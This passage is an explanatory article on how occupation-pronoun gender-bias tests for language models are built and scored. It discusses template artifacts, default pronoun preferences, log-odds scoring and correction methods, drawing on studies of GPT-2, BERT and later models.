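# Template artifacts in occupation-pronoun bias benchmarks: separating the effect of the occupation from the effect of the sentence

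## How an occupation-pronoun test produces a bias score

An occupation-pronoun test measures gender bias in a language model. The tester writes a sentence about a person in a named job, leaves the person's gender open, and records which pronoun the model favours. If the model favours "she" for a nurse and "he" for an engineer, testers usually conclude that it has absorbed a stereotype about the two jobs. Researchers have run such tests since at least 2018 and still use the early datasets. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), for example, applied one to Google's Gemma-2-9B.

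The occupation, the verb, and a model's general tendency to produce "he" more often than "she" can all affect which pronoun it produces in a test sentence. The bias score combines these effects into a single number.

### From probabilities to pronouns

Most current language models take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabulary as the next one. The common English pronouns are usually single tokens, which makes them easy to compare. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "The nurse said that", "he" had a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, and the remaining three quarters or so went to other tokens. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she". The tester reads both probabilities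 from a single pass through the sentence, without having the model generate any text.

BERT and its relatives are masked language models, trained to fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) hid the gendered word in sentences about professions and recorded the probabilities the models gave to words for the blank. Words after the blank also affect these probabilities. In "The nurse ran because ___ was late", both "ran" and "late" can affect which pronoun the model predicts.

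Some testers collect answers instead of probabilities. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, repeatedly asked models to fill a blank with either a masculine or a feminine pronoun, and treated the share of feminine answers as the probability of a feminine pronoun. They listed the masculine option first in half the runs and the feminine first in the other half, because option order is known to affect models' answers. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, also used a multiple-choice question, but they compared the model's probabilities for only the permitted pronouns, since a word like "the" can otherwise be more probable than any of them.

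### Pronoun prediction

In the simpler family of tests, the model supplies the pronoun. These tests use templates, also called sentence frames, which are fixed sentences with a slot for an occupation, such as "The [occupation] said that".

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) has an early set of 20 templates of the type "The [occupation] ate because he was hungry". Lu and colleagues used them to score how strongly a system linked the occupation to a pronoun already in the sentence, once with "he" and once with "she", rather than to predict the pronoun. For language models, they wrote four other templates that put the gendered word first, as in "He is a", and measured the probability of the occupation that followed. In their illustration, "doctor" had a log-probability of -9.72 after "He is a" and -9.77 after "She is a", so the male pronoun made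 "doctor" about 5% more likely. For "nurse" the figures were -8.99 and -8.97, a very small difference in the other direction.

This word order was deliberate because English text does not contain "he" and "she" equally often, and a model trained on it learns the imbalance. When the pronoun is already given, its general frequency does not affect the comparison. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019) measured bias in both directions, from gendered word to occupation and from occupation to gendered word. They warned that the second score is more easily influenced by the general disparity between male and female words.

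That direction nevertheless became common. Vig and colleagues extended the list from Lu and colleagues and cut each sentence off just before the pronoun. They combined the resulting 17 templates, six ending in "that" and eleven in "because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. This is a crossed design, meaning that every profession appears in every template, but it no longer included the control for pronoun frequency.

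Vig and colleagues also put "woman" and "man" in the slot to check that the pronoun probabilities reflected gender. The matching pronoun was more likely in all 17 templates, but the ratio varied widely between them. After "woman", "she" was between 2.5 and 45.1 times as likely as "he", and after "man", "he" was between 3.0 and 55.4 times as likely as "she". Since the template matters this much even when the noun specifies the person's gender, it probably also affects the result when the noun is an occupation such as "accountant".

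### Coreference

In the other family of tests, the sentence includes the pronoun, and the program has to work out whom it refers to. This relation between a pronoun and a person is called coreference, and programs that identify it are called coreference systems. Two research groups published datasets for testing these systems at about the same time.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences built from 40 occupations, which are classed as stereotypically male or female based on US labour statistics. Each sentence contains two people with different jobs. In Type 1 sentences, identifying the person the pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". In Type 2 sentences, the grammar is enough, as in "The secretary called the physician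 and told him about a new patient". Every sentence appears once with a male and once with a female pronoun. A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun matches the gender that dominates the job it refers to, and anti-stereotypical otherwise.

The bias score is the difference in accuracy between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy as F1, which combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of correct links it finds. The difference averaged 21.1 points across three systems. On the development half of the data, the one neural system scored 76.0 on pro-stereotypical Type 1 sentences and 49.4 on anti-stereotypical ones. On Type 2 sentences, where grammar helps, it scored 88.7 and 75.2.

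*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced Winogender, a test that names only one occupation per sentence. The other person is a participant, such as a passenger or a customer, or just "someone". Each of the 60 occupations has two templates, one in which the pronoun refers to the worker and one in which it refers to the participant. For example, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic, or "even though she was already dead", where "she" is the passenger. Each template is filled with both versions of the participant and three pronouns ("he", "she", "they"), which makes 720 sentences in total. Crowd workers judged every sentence ten times, and 94.9% of their answers matched the intended ones.

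Since changing the pronoun should not change the answer, any change counts as sensitivity to gender. A rule-based system gave different answers for 68% of the male-female sentence pairs, a statistical system for 28% and a neural one for 13%. All three also linked "he" to the worker more often than "she": 72% against 29% for the rule-based system, 71% against 63% for the statistical one, and 87% against 80% for the neural one. These rates cover the whole set of jobs, so they don't show how the systems treat paramedics in particular.

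Comparing jobs within Winogender is harder, because each occupation has its own pair of sentences. The paramedic never appears in the librarian's sentences, so the design is not crossed, and a difference between the two could come from the job, the sentence, or an error unrelated to gender. Rudinger and colleagues held that their test can demonstrate bias in a system but cannot prove its absence.

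### Two definitions of the score

A pronoun-prediction test gives two probabilities, P(he) and P(she), which the tester has to turn into one number. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun, 2022) uses the absolute difference between them, which can be called the pronoun gap. The main alternative is the he-she log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio P(he)/P(she). Zero means that the two pronouns are equally likely, positive values favour "he" and negative values favour "she". A value of 0.69 means that "he" is twice as likely as "she". For the GPT-2 figures above, the pronoun gap is 0.193 for "nurse" and 0.291 for "man", while the log-odds are about -1.98 and 2.57.

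The gap doesn't show which pronoun is more likely. It also grows whenever pronouns of any kind become more likely, and a pronoun is a more natural next word after "because" than after "wanted that". Alnegheimish and colleagues reported both the gap and the ratio P(he)/P(she) for the 17 templates, averaged over professions, and the two measures can disagree badly.

| Template | Pronoun gap | P(he)/P(she) |
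|---|---|---|
| The [occupation] wanted that | 0.006 | 1.982 |
| The [occupation] slept because | 0.132 | 1.899 |
| The [occupation] said that | 0.064 | 2.617 |
| The [occupation] cried because | 0.083 | 1.519 |

"Slept because" has 22 times the gap of "wanted that", though their ratios are nearly the same. "Cried because" has a larger gap than "said that" but favours "he" less strongly. Ranking templates by gap therefore partly ranks them by how likely a pronoun is to follow.

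Taking the logarithm of the ratio also fixes a problem with averaging. If one occupation has a ratio of 4 and another has a ratio of 1/4, they lean equally in opposite directions, but their mean ratio is 2.125, which looks like a preference for "he". The mean of their logarithms is zero. Hossain and colleagues used base-2 logarithms over 51 sentence frames and 60 occupations. Multiplying these values by 0.693 converts them to natural logarithms.

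Recording only the most likely pronoun discards far more information. Trinley and colleagues listed each model's top pronoun for 60 occupations, and for the small model OLMo-2-1B it was "he" for all of them, including nurse and secretary. The model might still favour "he" much less for a nurse than for a plumber, but the list could not show that difference.

### Taking the score apart

The he-she log-odds for one occupation in one template can be written as a sum:

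he-she log-odds = overall level + occupation effect + template effect + interaction + noise

The overall level is the average across every occupation and template in the test. It is related to the model's default pronoun preference when no occupation is named, but it also depends on which occupations and templates the test includes. The occupation effect is how far one occupation's average across templates departs from the overall level, and the template effect is how far one template's average across occupations departs from it. The interaction is the further departure specific to one occupation in one template. Noise is the variation between repeated measurements, which is small when the tester reads probabilities directly and larger when the tester samples answers. Without repeated measurements, the tester cannot separate noise from the interaction.

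This invented example has two occupations and two templates. The overall level is 0.9, so the model leans towards "he". The occupation effects are -1.2 for "nurse" and +1.2 for "engineer", and the template effects are -0.4 for "said that" and +0.4 for "drove because". The example has no interaction or noise.

| | said that | drove because |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.9 - 1.2 - 0.4 = -0.7 | 0.9 - 1.2 + 0.4 = 0.1 |
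| engineer | 0.9 + 1.2 - 0.4 = 1.7 | 0.9 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.5 |

A tester who used only "said that" would find "she" about twice as likely as "he" for the nurse and would report a female stereotype. One who used only "drove because" would find a slight preference for "he" and might report no stereotype, or a reversed one. Both measurements would be correct. The difference between the engineer and the nurse is 2.4 in either column, because the overall level and the template effect are the same for both jobs and cancel in the subtraction.

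The sentence's effect cancels only when both jobs are tested in the same template. If the test had paired the nurse only with "said that" and the engineer only with "drove because", the difference would be 3.2. With the pairing reversed, it would be 1.6. The same model would appear twice as stereotyped under the first pairing as under the second.

An interaction between occupation and template is harder to handle. If the nurse's score rises by 0.3 in "drove because" and falls by 0.3 in "said that", and the engineer's score does the reverse, the difference between the jobs becomes 3.0 in the first template and 1.8 in the second. The average is still 2.4, but neither template gives that value, so a general claim about nurses and engineers has to rest on more than one sentence.

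### A real preference, but for what?

Researchers disagree about whether a model's pronoun preference comes from the occupation or from the rest of the sentence, but nobody in this literature disputes that the preference is real. If GPT-2 favours "she" after "The nurse said that", text generated from that prompt will tend to show it.

Vig and colleagues measure bias as the ratio of the two probabilities, so a perfectly unbiased model would score exactly 1. Any departure from 1 counts as bias, whether the occupation or the rest of the sentence caused it. Alnegheimish and colleagues objected that short templates tend to bring out a model's default behaviour, so the resulting pronoun may have little to do with the occupation. A template artifact, in this sense, is a measured gender association that comes from the sentence or the design of the dataset rather than from the occupation. Kumar and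 colleagues asked whether agreement with human stereotypes is a stable property of a model or a product of testing sentences in isolation. The wording of the prompt can also affect the result. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that prompts that make a gender test obvious push models away from "he" and towards "they".

Comparing versions of the same sentence gives better evidence of stereotyping than a single ratio does. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. They made four versions of each sentence by swapping the two jobs and the pronoun. A model that always picks the subject of the sentence, or always picks the nurse (perhaps because junior staff are likelier to be scolded for lateness), gives the same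 answer when only the pronoun changes. Only a model that matches jobs to pronouns picks the nurse for "she" and the doctor for "he" in both word orders. On average, the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". A general preference for "he" does not explain this pattern. However, because each of the 15 sentence frames had its own pair of jobs, the study could not show how far the result for one pair would hold in other frames.

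A model shows an occupational stereotype if replacing one job with another in the same sentence shifts the pronoun in the direction of the human stereotype, and if this also happens in other sentences. A high score for one job in one template is not enough to establish that, and a stereotype can be present even when a job's score is near zero. For example, the invented nurse in "drove because" scores 0.1, which is still 2.4 below the engineer. A model that writes "he" for everyone, whatever their work, also has a gender bias, but it is a bias about people in general, which a table of occupations is poorly suited to detect.

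## What the model prefers when the occupation is removed

A tester can check for a general pronoun preference by removing the occupation from the sentence and measuring again. If the model still prefers "he", something other than the occupation must be causing at least part of the preference. In 2022, Alnegheimish and colleagues ran this test on four models from the 2019 GPT-2 family. They found a strong default towards "he" and suspected that short templates mostly measure this default. Their score averages over all the occupations in the test, so it shows the default but gives much less information about how strongly occupations affect the pronoun.

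### The removal test

Alnegheimish and colleagues tested the 17 templates from Vig and colleagues in three versions. The first named an occupation, as in "The metalsmith said that". The second replaced the occupation with "person", and the third left the slot empty. They averaged the pronoun gap for each version. The last two columns below give the share of the original gap that remained.

| Model | Occupation | "Person" | Empty slot | Left with "person" | Left with empty slot |
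|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2 | 0.173 | 0.120 | 0.092 | 69% | 53% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.048 | 77% | 29% |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 56% | 17% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.175 | 0.131 | 0.059 | 75% | 34% |

When "person" replaced the occupation, more than half of the gap remained in every model. Alnegheimish and colleagues took this as support for their suspicion. But the two ways of removing the occupation give very different results. For GPT-2 medium, 56% of the gap remains by one method and 17% by the other.

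To check whether the default exists without a sentence, Alnegheimish and colleagues also gave each model only the marker that begins a text and recorded how likely each pronoun was as the first word. In all four models, the male forms ("he", "his", "him") were the most likely, followed by the forms of "they" and then the female forms. All of these probabilities were tiny, plotted on a scale from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Texts rarely open with a pronoun, so this is evidence of a male lean in GPT-2, but not of its size in the middle of a sentence about somebody.

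### How likely is any pronoun?

These results are hard to interpret because the pronoun gap also depends on how likely the model is to use a pronoun at all. The study's full list of templates, sorted here from the highest ratio of "he" to "she" to the lowest, shows how much this matters.

| Template | P(he)/P(she) | Pronoun gap |
|---|---|---|
| The [occupation] drove because | 4.004 | 0.266 |
| The [occupation] laughed because | 2.763 | 0.184 |
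| The [occupation] ran because | 2.681 | 0.160 |
| The [occupation] was promoted because | 2.677 | 0.162 |
| The [occupation] said that | 2.617 | 0.064 |
| The [occupation] was fired because | 2.571 | 0.168 |
| The [occupation] ate because | 2.559 | 0.198 |
| The [occupation] stayed up because | 2.521 | 0.173 |
| The [occupation] wished that | 2.396 | 0.088 |
| The [occupation] desired that | 2.367 | 0.040 |
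| The [occupation] went home because | 2.317 | 0.174 |
| The [occupation] yelled that | 2.268 | 0.100 |
| The [occupation] yelled because | 2.178 | 0.136 |
| The [occupation] wanted that | 1.982 | 0.006 |
| The [occupation] whispered that | 1.956 | 0.087 |
| The [occupation] slept because | 1.899 | 0.132 |
| The [occupation] cried because | 1.519 | 0.083 |

Every template favours "he" on average. Alnegheimish and colleagues also concluded that templates ending in "because" produce more bias than those ending in "that". The gap supports this conclusion, with a mean of 0.167 for "because" and 0.064 for "that", a factor of 2.6. But the mean ratios are nearly the same, at 2.52 and 2.26, and "drove because" alone accounts for about half of the difference between them. The same pattern holds when the verb is kept constant. In the two templates with "yelled", changing "that" to "because" raises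 the gap from 0.100 to 0.136 while the ratio falls slightly.

"Wanted that" and "slept because" are the clearest case, with similar ratios but very different gaps. If each pair of averages came from a single prompt, "he" and "she" together would have about 2% of the probability after "wanted that" and about 43% after "slept because".

The study's other example, that "desired" is a more powerful and masculine verb than "wanted", is slightly better supported. The gap is nearly seven times as large for "desired that", and the ratio is also higher, at 2.37 against 1.98. Later rewording experiments test the effects of single words more directly.

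The same problem affects the removal test, especially when the slot is empty. "The said that" is ungrammatical, so a model may well assign less probability to pronouns after it than after a grammatical prompt. Suppose that "he" has a probability of 0.24 and "she" 0.08 with an occupation in the slot, and that these fall to 0.06 and 0.02 when the slot is empty. The gap shrinks from 0.16 to 0.04, which is 25% of its original size, but "he" is still three times as likely as "she", so the he-she log-odds have not changed. The low shares in the last column of the removal table may therefore understate the default. The comparison with "person" is safer because "The person said that" is grammatical.

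### What the average conceals

Even a perfect measure of a model's default preference would not show how much the occupation affects its choice of pronoun. The invented example below, with two models and three jobs, shows why.

| | Model A: P(he) | Model A: P(she) | Model B: P(he) | Model B: P(she) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| accountant | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
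| engineer | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| person | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Model A has strong stereotypes and Model B treats all three jobs alike, but both have a mean gap of 0.20 over the jobs and a gap of 0.14 for "person". Removing the occupation would therefore leave 70% of the gap in either model, which is close to the result for distilGPT-2.

Averaging over occupations mostly hides the effects of individual occupations, so the removal test shows where the scores are centered but not how much they vary between occupations. GPT-2's scores vary in a way that a default shared by all occupations can't explain. In "The [occupation] said that", "he" is on average 2.6 times as likely as "she", but in the example from Vig and colleagues, "she" was about seven times as likely as "he" when the occupation was "nurse".

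The study's own numbers may reflect the same spread. The mean gap is 0.131 in the template table but 0.164 in the removal test for GPT-2 small, the model the table most likely describes. The discrepancy may arise because the table averages signed differences, so that jobs favouring "she" cancel some of those favouring "he", while the removal test averages absolute differences. This is a guess, since Alnegheimish and colleagues do not say.

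Saliency scores estimate how strongly each word of the prompt influences a model's output. If a model followed its default regardless of the occupation, the occupation should score low. In three of the four models, the occupation scored well above the last word of the template: 0.503 against 0.160 in distilGPT-2, 0.404 against 0.127 in GPT-2 medium, and 0.672 against 0.110 in the largest model. In GPT-2 small, the last word scored higher, at 0.430 against 0.357 for the occupation.

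These scores are evidence against the idea that models overlook the occupation in a short template, but they aren't conclusive. Alnegheimish and colleagues added up the scores of all the tokens in a job title, which favours long titles. A word can also affect the output without shifting probability between "she" and "he", for example by making both pronouns more likely.

### Prompts from Wikipedia

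Alnegheimish and colleagues proposed replacing templates with sentences that people had written. They collected sentences about each occupation in Wikipedia's catalogue, then dropped gender-specific titles, such as "actress", and sentences about a field of work rather than a worker. This left 893 professions for annotation. Annotators shortened each sentence, replaced other words that revealed the job with neutral ones, and added a word such as "where" or "because" to invite a pronoun. One resulting prompt is "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where". The prompts average 16 words, compared with about four for the templates.

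The models separated "he" from "she" much less after the Wikipedia prompts than after the templates. Alnegheimish and colleagues measured the separation with the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the amount of shifting needed to turn the distribution of probabilities for "she" into the one for "he". For GPT-2 small, the distance was 0.131 with templates and 0.045 with Wikipedia prompts. Across the four models, it was about three to five times as high with templates. A second measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, gave similar results.

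They attribute the difference to the simplicity of the templates. But both measures, like the pronoun gap, depend on the size of the probabilities, and they report no he/she ratios for the Wikipedia prompts. Both "he" and "she" may be unlikely after a definition of a silversmith cut off after "where", so the distance would shrink even if the model's preference for one pronoun over the other stayed the same.

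The removal test also works differently here, because deleting the word "silversmith" leaves a prompt that still describes a person who crafts objects from silver. Most of the information about the job remains, which may be why the results are so irregular.

| Model | Occupation | "Person" | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.058 |
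| GPT-2 medium | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

Replacing the job title with "person" left the gap unchanged in GPT-2 medium and increased it in GPT-2 large. Neither result shows whether the model has a stereotype about the occupation. Alnegheimish and colleagues favoured the Wikipedia prompts but warned that it would be risky to call either evaluation more accurate. Other studies have tested whether either kind of prompt predicts what models do in ordinary text.

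### Is "person" neutral?

The comparison with "person" assumes that the word has no gender, but there is good evidence that it leans male in English text. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, studied word embeddings built from more than 630 billion words of web text. An embedding is a list of numbers that records the contexts in which a word occurs. Words for people in general, such as "somebody" and "humanity", occurred in contexts more like those of words for men than those of words for women, a medium-sized difference (0.465 standard deviations). *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) found a similar pattern in two collections of fiction, where a model that assigned a gender to "person" or "people" assigned the masculine about twice as often as the feminine.

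Language models show the same lean toward "he". In *Stereotype and Skew* (2021), de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues replaced every job in the WinoBias Type 2 sentences with "person" and had BERT choose between "he" and "she". It chose "she" in only 12% to 16% of the sentences, depending on whether they made the person look competent, incompetent or neither.

When GPT-2 favours "he" after "The person said that", part of the preference may come from the word "person", and the rest from the model's general default or the remaining words. Replacing the occupation with a neutral word cannot separate these sources, and a different neutral word might give a different baseline. *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models* (2025) reports such differences in systems that generate a voice to match a written description. One model produced a female voice 76% of the time with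 no description, 93% with "person" and 72% with "ordinary person". In another model, the figures were 71%, 57% and 81%, so the same changes of wording had the opposite effects.

German has two common nouns for a person of either sex, the feminine "die Person" and the masculine "der Mensch". In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to describe a person, using German prompts that gave no occupation or other stereotypical detail. Half of the models described more women and half more men, and the results tended to follow the grammatical gender of the noun in the prompt.

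The rest of the sentence matters too, even when none of its words has an obvious link to gender. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024), Belem, Seshadri and colleagues tested 28 models on pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun. They selected sentences, such as "We appreciate that he's here", whose other words occur about equally often near "he" and near "she" in a large training corpus. They counted a model as neutral on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as likely as the other. By this standard, models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences.

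The direction of the preference also changed with the test set. On very short generated sentences, MPT 30B preferred the female version more often than the male one, by 58 percentage points. On the WinoBias sentences that passed the same filter, it preferred the male version by 72 points. All the models leaned male on those sentences, which still mention occupations, though only weakly gendered ones. A model's default pronoun preference therefore depends on the kind of sentence, so a tester has to measure it in the same sentences used to test the occupations.

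### Subtracting the default

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed a correction that does this for masked language models such as BERT. Instead of replacing the occupation with another noun, the tester hides it. The procedure for the sentence "He is a programmer" goes as follows:

1. Hide the pronoun, giving "___ is a programmer", and record the probability of "he" in the blank.
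2. Hide the occupation as well, giving "___ is a ___", and record the probability of "he" in the first blank.
3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm. The result shows how much the word "programmer" raised or lowered the probability of "he".
4. Do the same for "she" and subtract the result from the one for "he".

The score for each pronoun is log(P(pronoun with occupation visible) / P(pronoun with occupation hidden)). The score for "he" minus the score for "she" equals the he-she log-odds with the occupation visible minus the he-she log-odds with it hidden. The numbers below are invented.

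| | P(he) | P(she) | Log-odds | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| occupation hidden | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 | 0 |
| programmer | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 | 0.41 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.40 | -0.69 | -2.08 |

For the programmer, the probability of "he" rises from 0.40 to 0.60, a log change of ln(1.5) = 0.41, and the probability of "she" stays at 0.10, a change of 0, so the difference is 0.41. For the nurse, "he" becomes half as likely (-0.69) and "she" four times as likely (1.39), so the difference is -2.08. Before the correction, the programmer seems more strongly gendered, because "he" is six times as likely as "she", while for the nurse "she" is only twice as likely as "he". After the correction, the programmer is close to the model's default and the nurse is far from it.

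The correction removes the lean the model shows in a template when the occupation is removed, including the lean that comes from the verb. It subtracts the same number from every job's score in that template, so the differences between jobs don't change. The scores for programmer and nurse are about 2.5 apart both before and after. A tester who only compares jobs within one template doesn't need the correction. It is useful for judging whether a single job leans male or female, or for comparing scores from different templates. It cannot remove an interaction between a job and a sentence.

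The correction's zero point is also open to question. BERT could fill the second blank in "___ is a ___" with "doctor", but also with "genius" or "liar", so the baseline describes people in general rather than the average worker. This affects the best-known result from Kurita and colleagues, that 88.5% of job titles leaned male in BERT after the correction. The titles came from the 1,000 highest-paid entries in a list of public employees in Montgomery County, Maryland. But 80.0% of positive character traits, 78.9% of negative traits and 84.0% of job skills also leaned male, so much of the lean probably has little to do with jobs, and the correction has not removed it.

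Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, applied the correction to three groups of 20 occupations in BERT. Mostly male occupations scored 1.00 towards men and mostly female ones 0.83 towards women. Occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women still scored 0.41 towards men. A general male lean seems to remain here too, but it cannot explain the difference of 1.83 between the mostly male and mostly female occupations.

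A version of the correction can make the lean worse. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues hid both occupations in each WinoBias sentence, divided by the resulting probabilities, and recorded which pronoun scored higher. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, started with a slight lean towards "she" and ended with a strong one towards "he". Their measure of its general lean rose from 9.2 to 46.6 points. In BERT, the same measure fell only from 43.8 to 41.6. They abandoned the method because it tended to reduce stereotyping but strengthen the general lean, which it was meant to reduce.

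GPT-2 and most current models process text only from left to right, so hiding a word this way doesn't work with them. The nearest equivalent is to subtract the log-odds for "person" from the log-odds for the occupation. Comparisons between occupations would still be valid, but the zero point would depend on the gender association of "person".

### Is a default "he" a bias?

If a model writes "he" about everyone, subtracting its default removes that bias from the score. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues argued against ignoring it. They wrote that a system that assigns male pronouns to every profession does not stereotype any of them, but is heavily biased because it reflects the assumption that men dominate the workplace. They called this general preference for one gender "skew" and distinguished it from "stereotype", the tendency to match pronouns to jobs.

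Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, tested the model Qwen2.5 with sentences such as "The athlete was waiting on the steps. It was obvious that". After gender-neutral nouns like "athlete", the model gave "he" the highest probability, followed by "she" and then "they", which was only about 12% as likely as "he". They argued that such output reinforces the idea of men as the norm and can erase people who use "they" as their pronoun.

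The main counterargument is that English writers have long used "he" for a person whose gender they don't know. Bailey and colleagues accept that this convention, rather than a gender bias, may explain how often "he" appears in text. A model that has learned the convention may use "he" without representing the person as a man.

The convention of using masculine words generically can explain part of a model's preference for "he", but it is only a partial defence because readers may still picture a man. Bartl and colleagues cite experiments in which readers took supposedly generic masculine words to refer mainly to men, and *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) treats language models' use of such words as a bias for this reason. Bailey and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the words that can serve as masculine generics, and "person" was still closer to the words for men.

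The harm a default does also depends on whether a model has to choose a gender. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes models that wrote "the person is arranging flowers" when asked what an image showed. When asked to guess whether the person was male or female, they mostly answered male, even for some jobs that women dominate. A test that compares only "he" with "she" forces the same choice and can overstate how much a default matters in use.

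Whether the default counts as a bias affects the overall verdict on a model but not claims about occupations, so testers have good reason to report the default as well. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) does this for translation with a separate score, "prior bias", measured on sentences with no cue to the person's gender. Llama 2 and TowerBase chose masculine forms about 85% of the time, and TowerInstruct, which is trained to follow instructions, did so about 75% of the time. The test sentences still name professions, so the score is an average over jobs.

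A single number can't describe the gender preference of every model, because older and newer models can lean in opposite directions. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred the character's gender from the name. GPT-2 XL, which they ran for comparison, made 82% of its characters male. In the newer models' stories, fewer than 20% of the characters were men for the median occupation. Chen and colleagues suspect that later training to make models helpful and harmless caused the change, though GPT-2 XL differs from the newer models in many other ways.

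The occupations still followed the familiar order. Chen and colleagues ranked them by their share of male characters and compared the ranking with human ratings of how masculine each job seems. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order) ranged from 0.46 to 0.74 across the ten models. A removal test on these models would probably show a default towards women, but it would not show that the models still made engineers male more often than they did nurses.

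## How the other words in the sentence shift the pronoun

A model's default pronoun changes with the kind of sentence, so testers need to know which words change it and by how much. Some templates contain words with an obvious link to gender. In the list by Lu and colleagues, workers drive because they are late, cry because they are sad, lose their jobs for being lazy and win promotion for being hardworking. If the training text more often describes men driving and women crying, these verbs will shift the model's choice of pronoun whatever the job. GPT-2 did favour "he" most strongly after "drove because" and least after "cried because".

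Grammar can also shift which pronoun a model favours, even when no word in the sentence is linked to gender. After "The chef said that", the tester compares "he" with "she". After "The recipe was crafted by", the tester compares "him" with "her", but "her" can also be a possessive, as in "by her mother", where the male form is "his". A model that reads from left to right gives "her" the combined probability of both uses, so a passive template can seem to favour women for a reason unrelated to chefs or recipes.

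The form of the pronoun also affects which jobs look biased. *WinoPron* (2024) tested the coreference model SpanBERT-large with pronouns in different grammatical cases. The model linked jobs such as engineer and painter too often to "he", and jobs such as practitioner and chef too often to "his". Secretary was among the jobs it linked too rarely to "he", "him" and "his" alike.

Not every change of wording matters. Kotek and colleagues found that the grammatical position of the two jobs in their test sentences had no significant effect on which job the models picked.

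### Present, past and future

Touileb (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Negation and Grammatical Tense on Bias Probes*, varied the verb tense in an occupation-pronoun test. Touileb took 353 occupations in which the shares of men and women in Norway clearly differ, translated them into English, and put them into the template "[pronoun] works as a/an [occupation]". Touileb then recorded which pronoun each of four masked language models assigned a higher probability. For some occupations, changing the verb changed which pronoun was more likely.

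| Model | Reversed by "worked as" | Of these, to "he" | Reversed by "will work as" | Of these, to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8.4% | 100% | 2.9% | 20% |
| BERT large | 17.0% | 100% | 7.5% | 58% |
| RoBERTa | 9.5% | 94% | 10.1% | 94% |
| RoBERTa large | 7.2% | 92% | 8.9% | 81% |

In the past tense, nearly all the reversals went towards "he". A template effect would produce this pattern, because if the past tense moved every job towards "he" by the same amount, only the jobs that slightly favoured "she" would switch. An interaction between job and tense would probably reverse some jobs in each direction. The past tense may therefore have moved all the jobs towards "he" and left their order mostly intact. A count of reversals can't confirm this, because a job can move a long way without switching pronoun.

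Touileb tentatively suggests that past-tense sentences reflect who used to do a job, while future-tense sentences describe possibilities, including jobs from which women were once excluded. This explanation fits most of the Norwegian models in the same study. In three of the four, the past tense moved most of the reversed jobs towards "he", and in three of the four, "will work as" moved most of them towards "she". But in three of the four English models, the future tense also favoured "he", which the explanation does not predict.

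Touileb also added "not" to the templates and concluded that negation has little effect, because fewer than 16% of occupations changed sides in 24 of 32 comparisons. By that standard, most changes of tense have little effect too, since 19 of the 24 tense comparisons also fall below 16%. Still, one might expect negation to have a much larger effect than tense, because "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) describes a similar failure, in which models gave "men" the higher probability both in a template about a profession and in its negation. These models seem to respond more to the associations of the job title than to what the sentence says about it.

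### Rewording a template

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewrote the templates of four earlier bias tests while keeping their content roughly the same. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive voice, replaced words with synonyms, altered punctuation or added a phrase. A small group of language-processing experts voted on which edits to keep. All the results come from RoBERTa, which is an old model.

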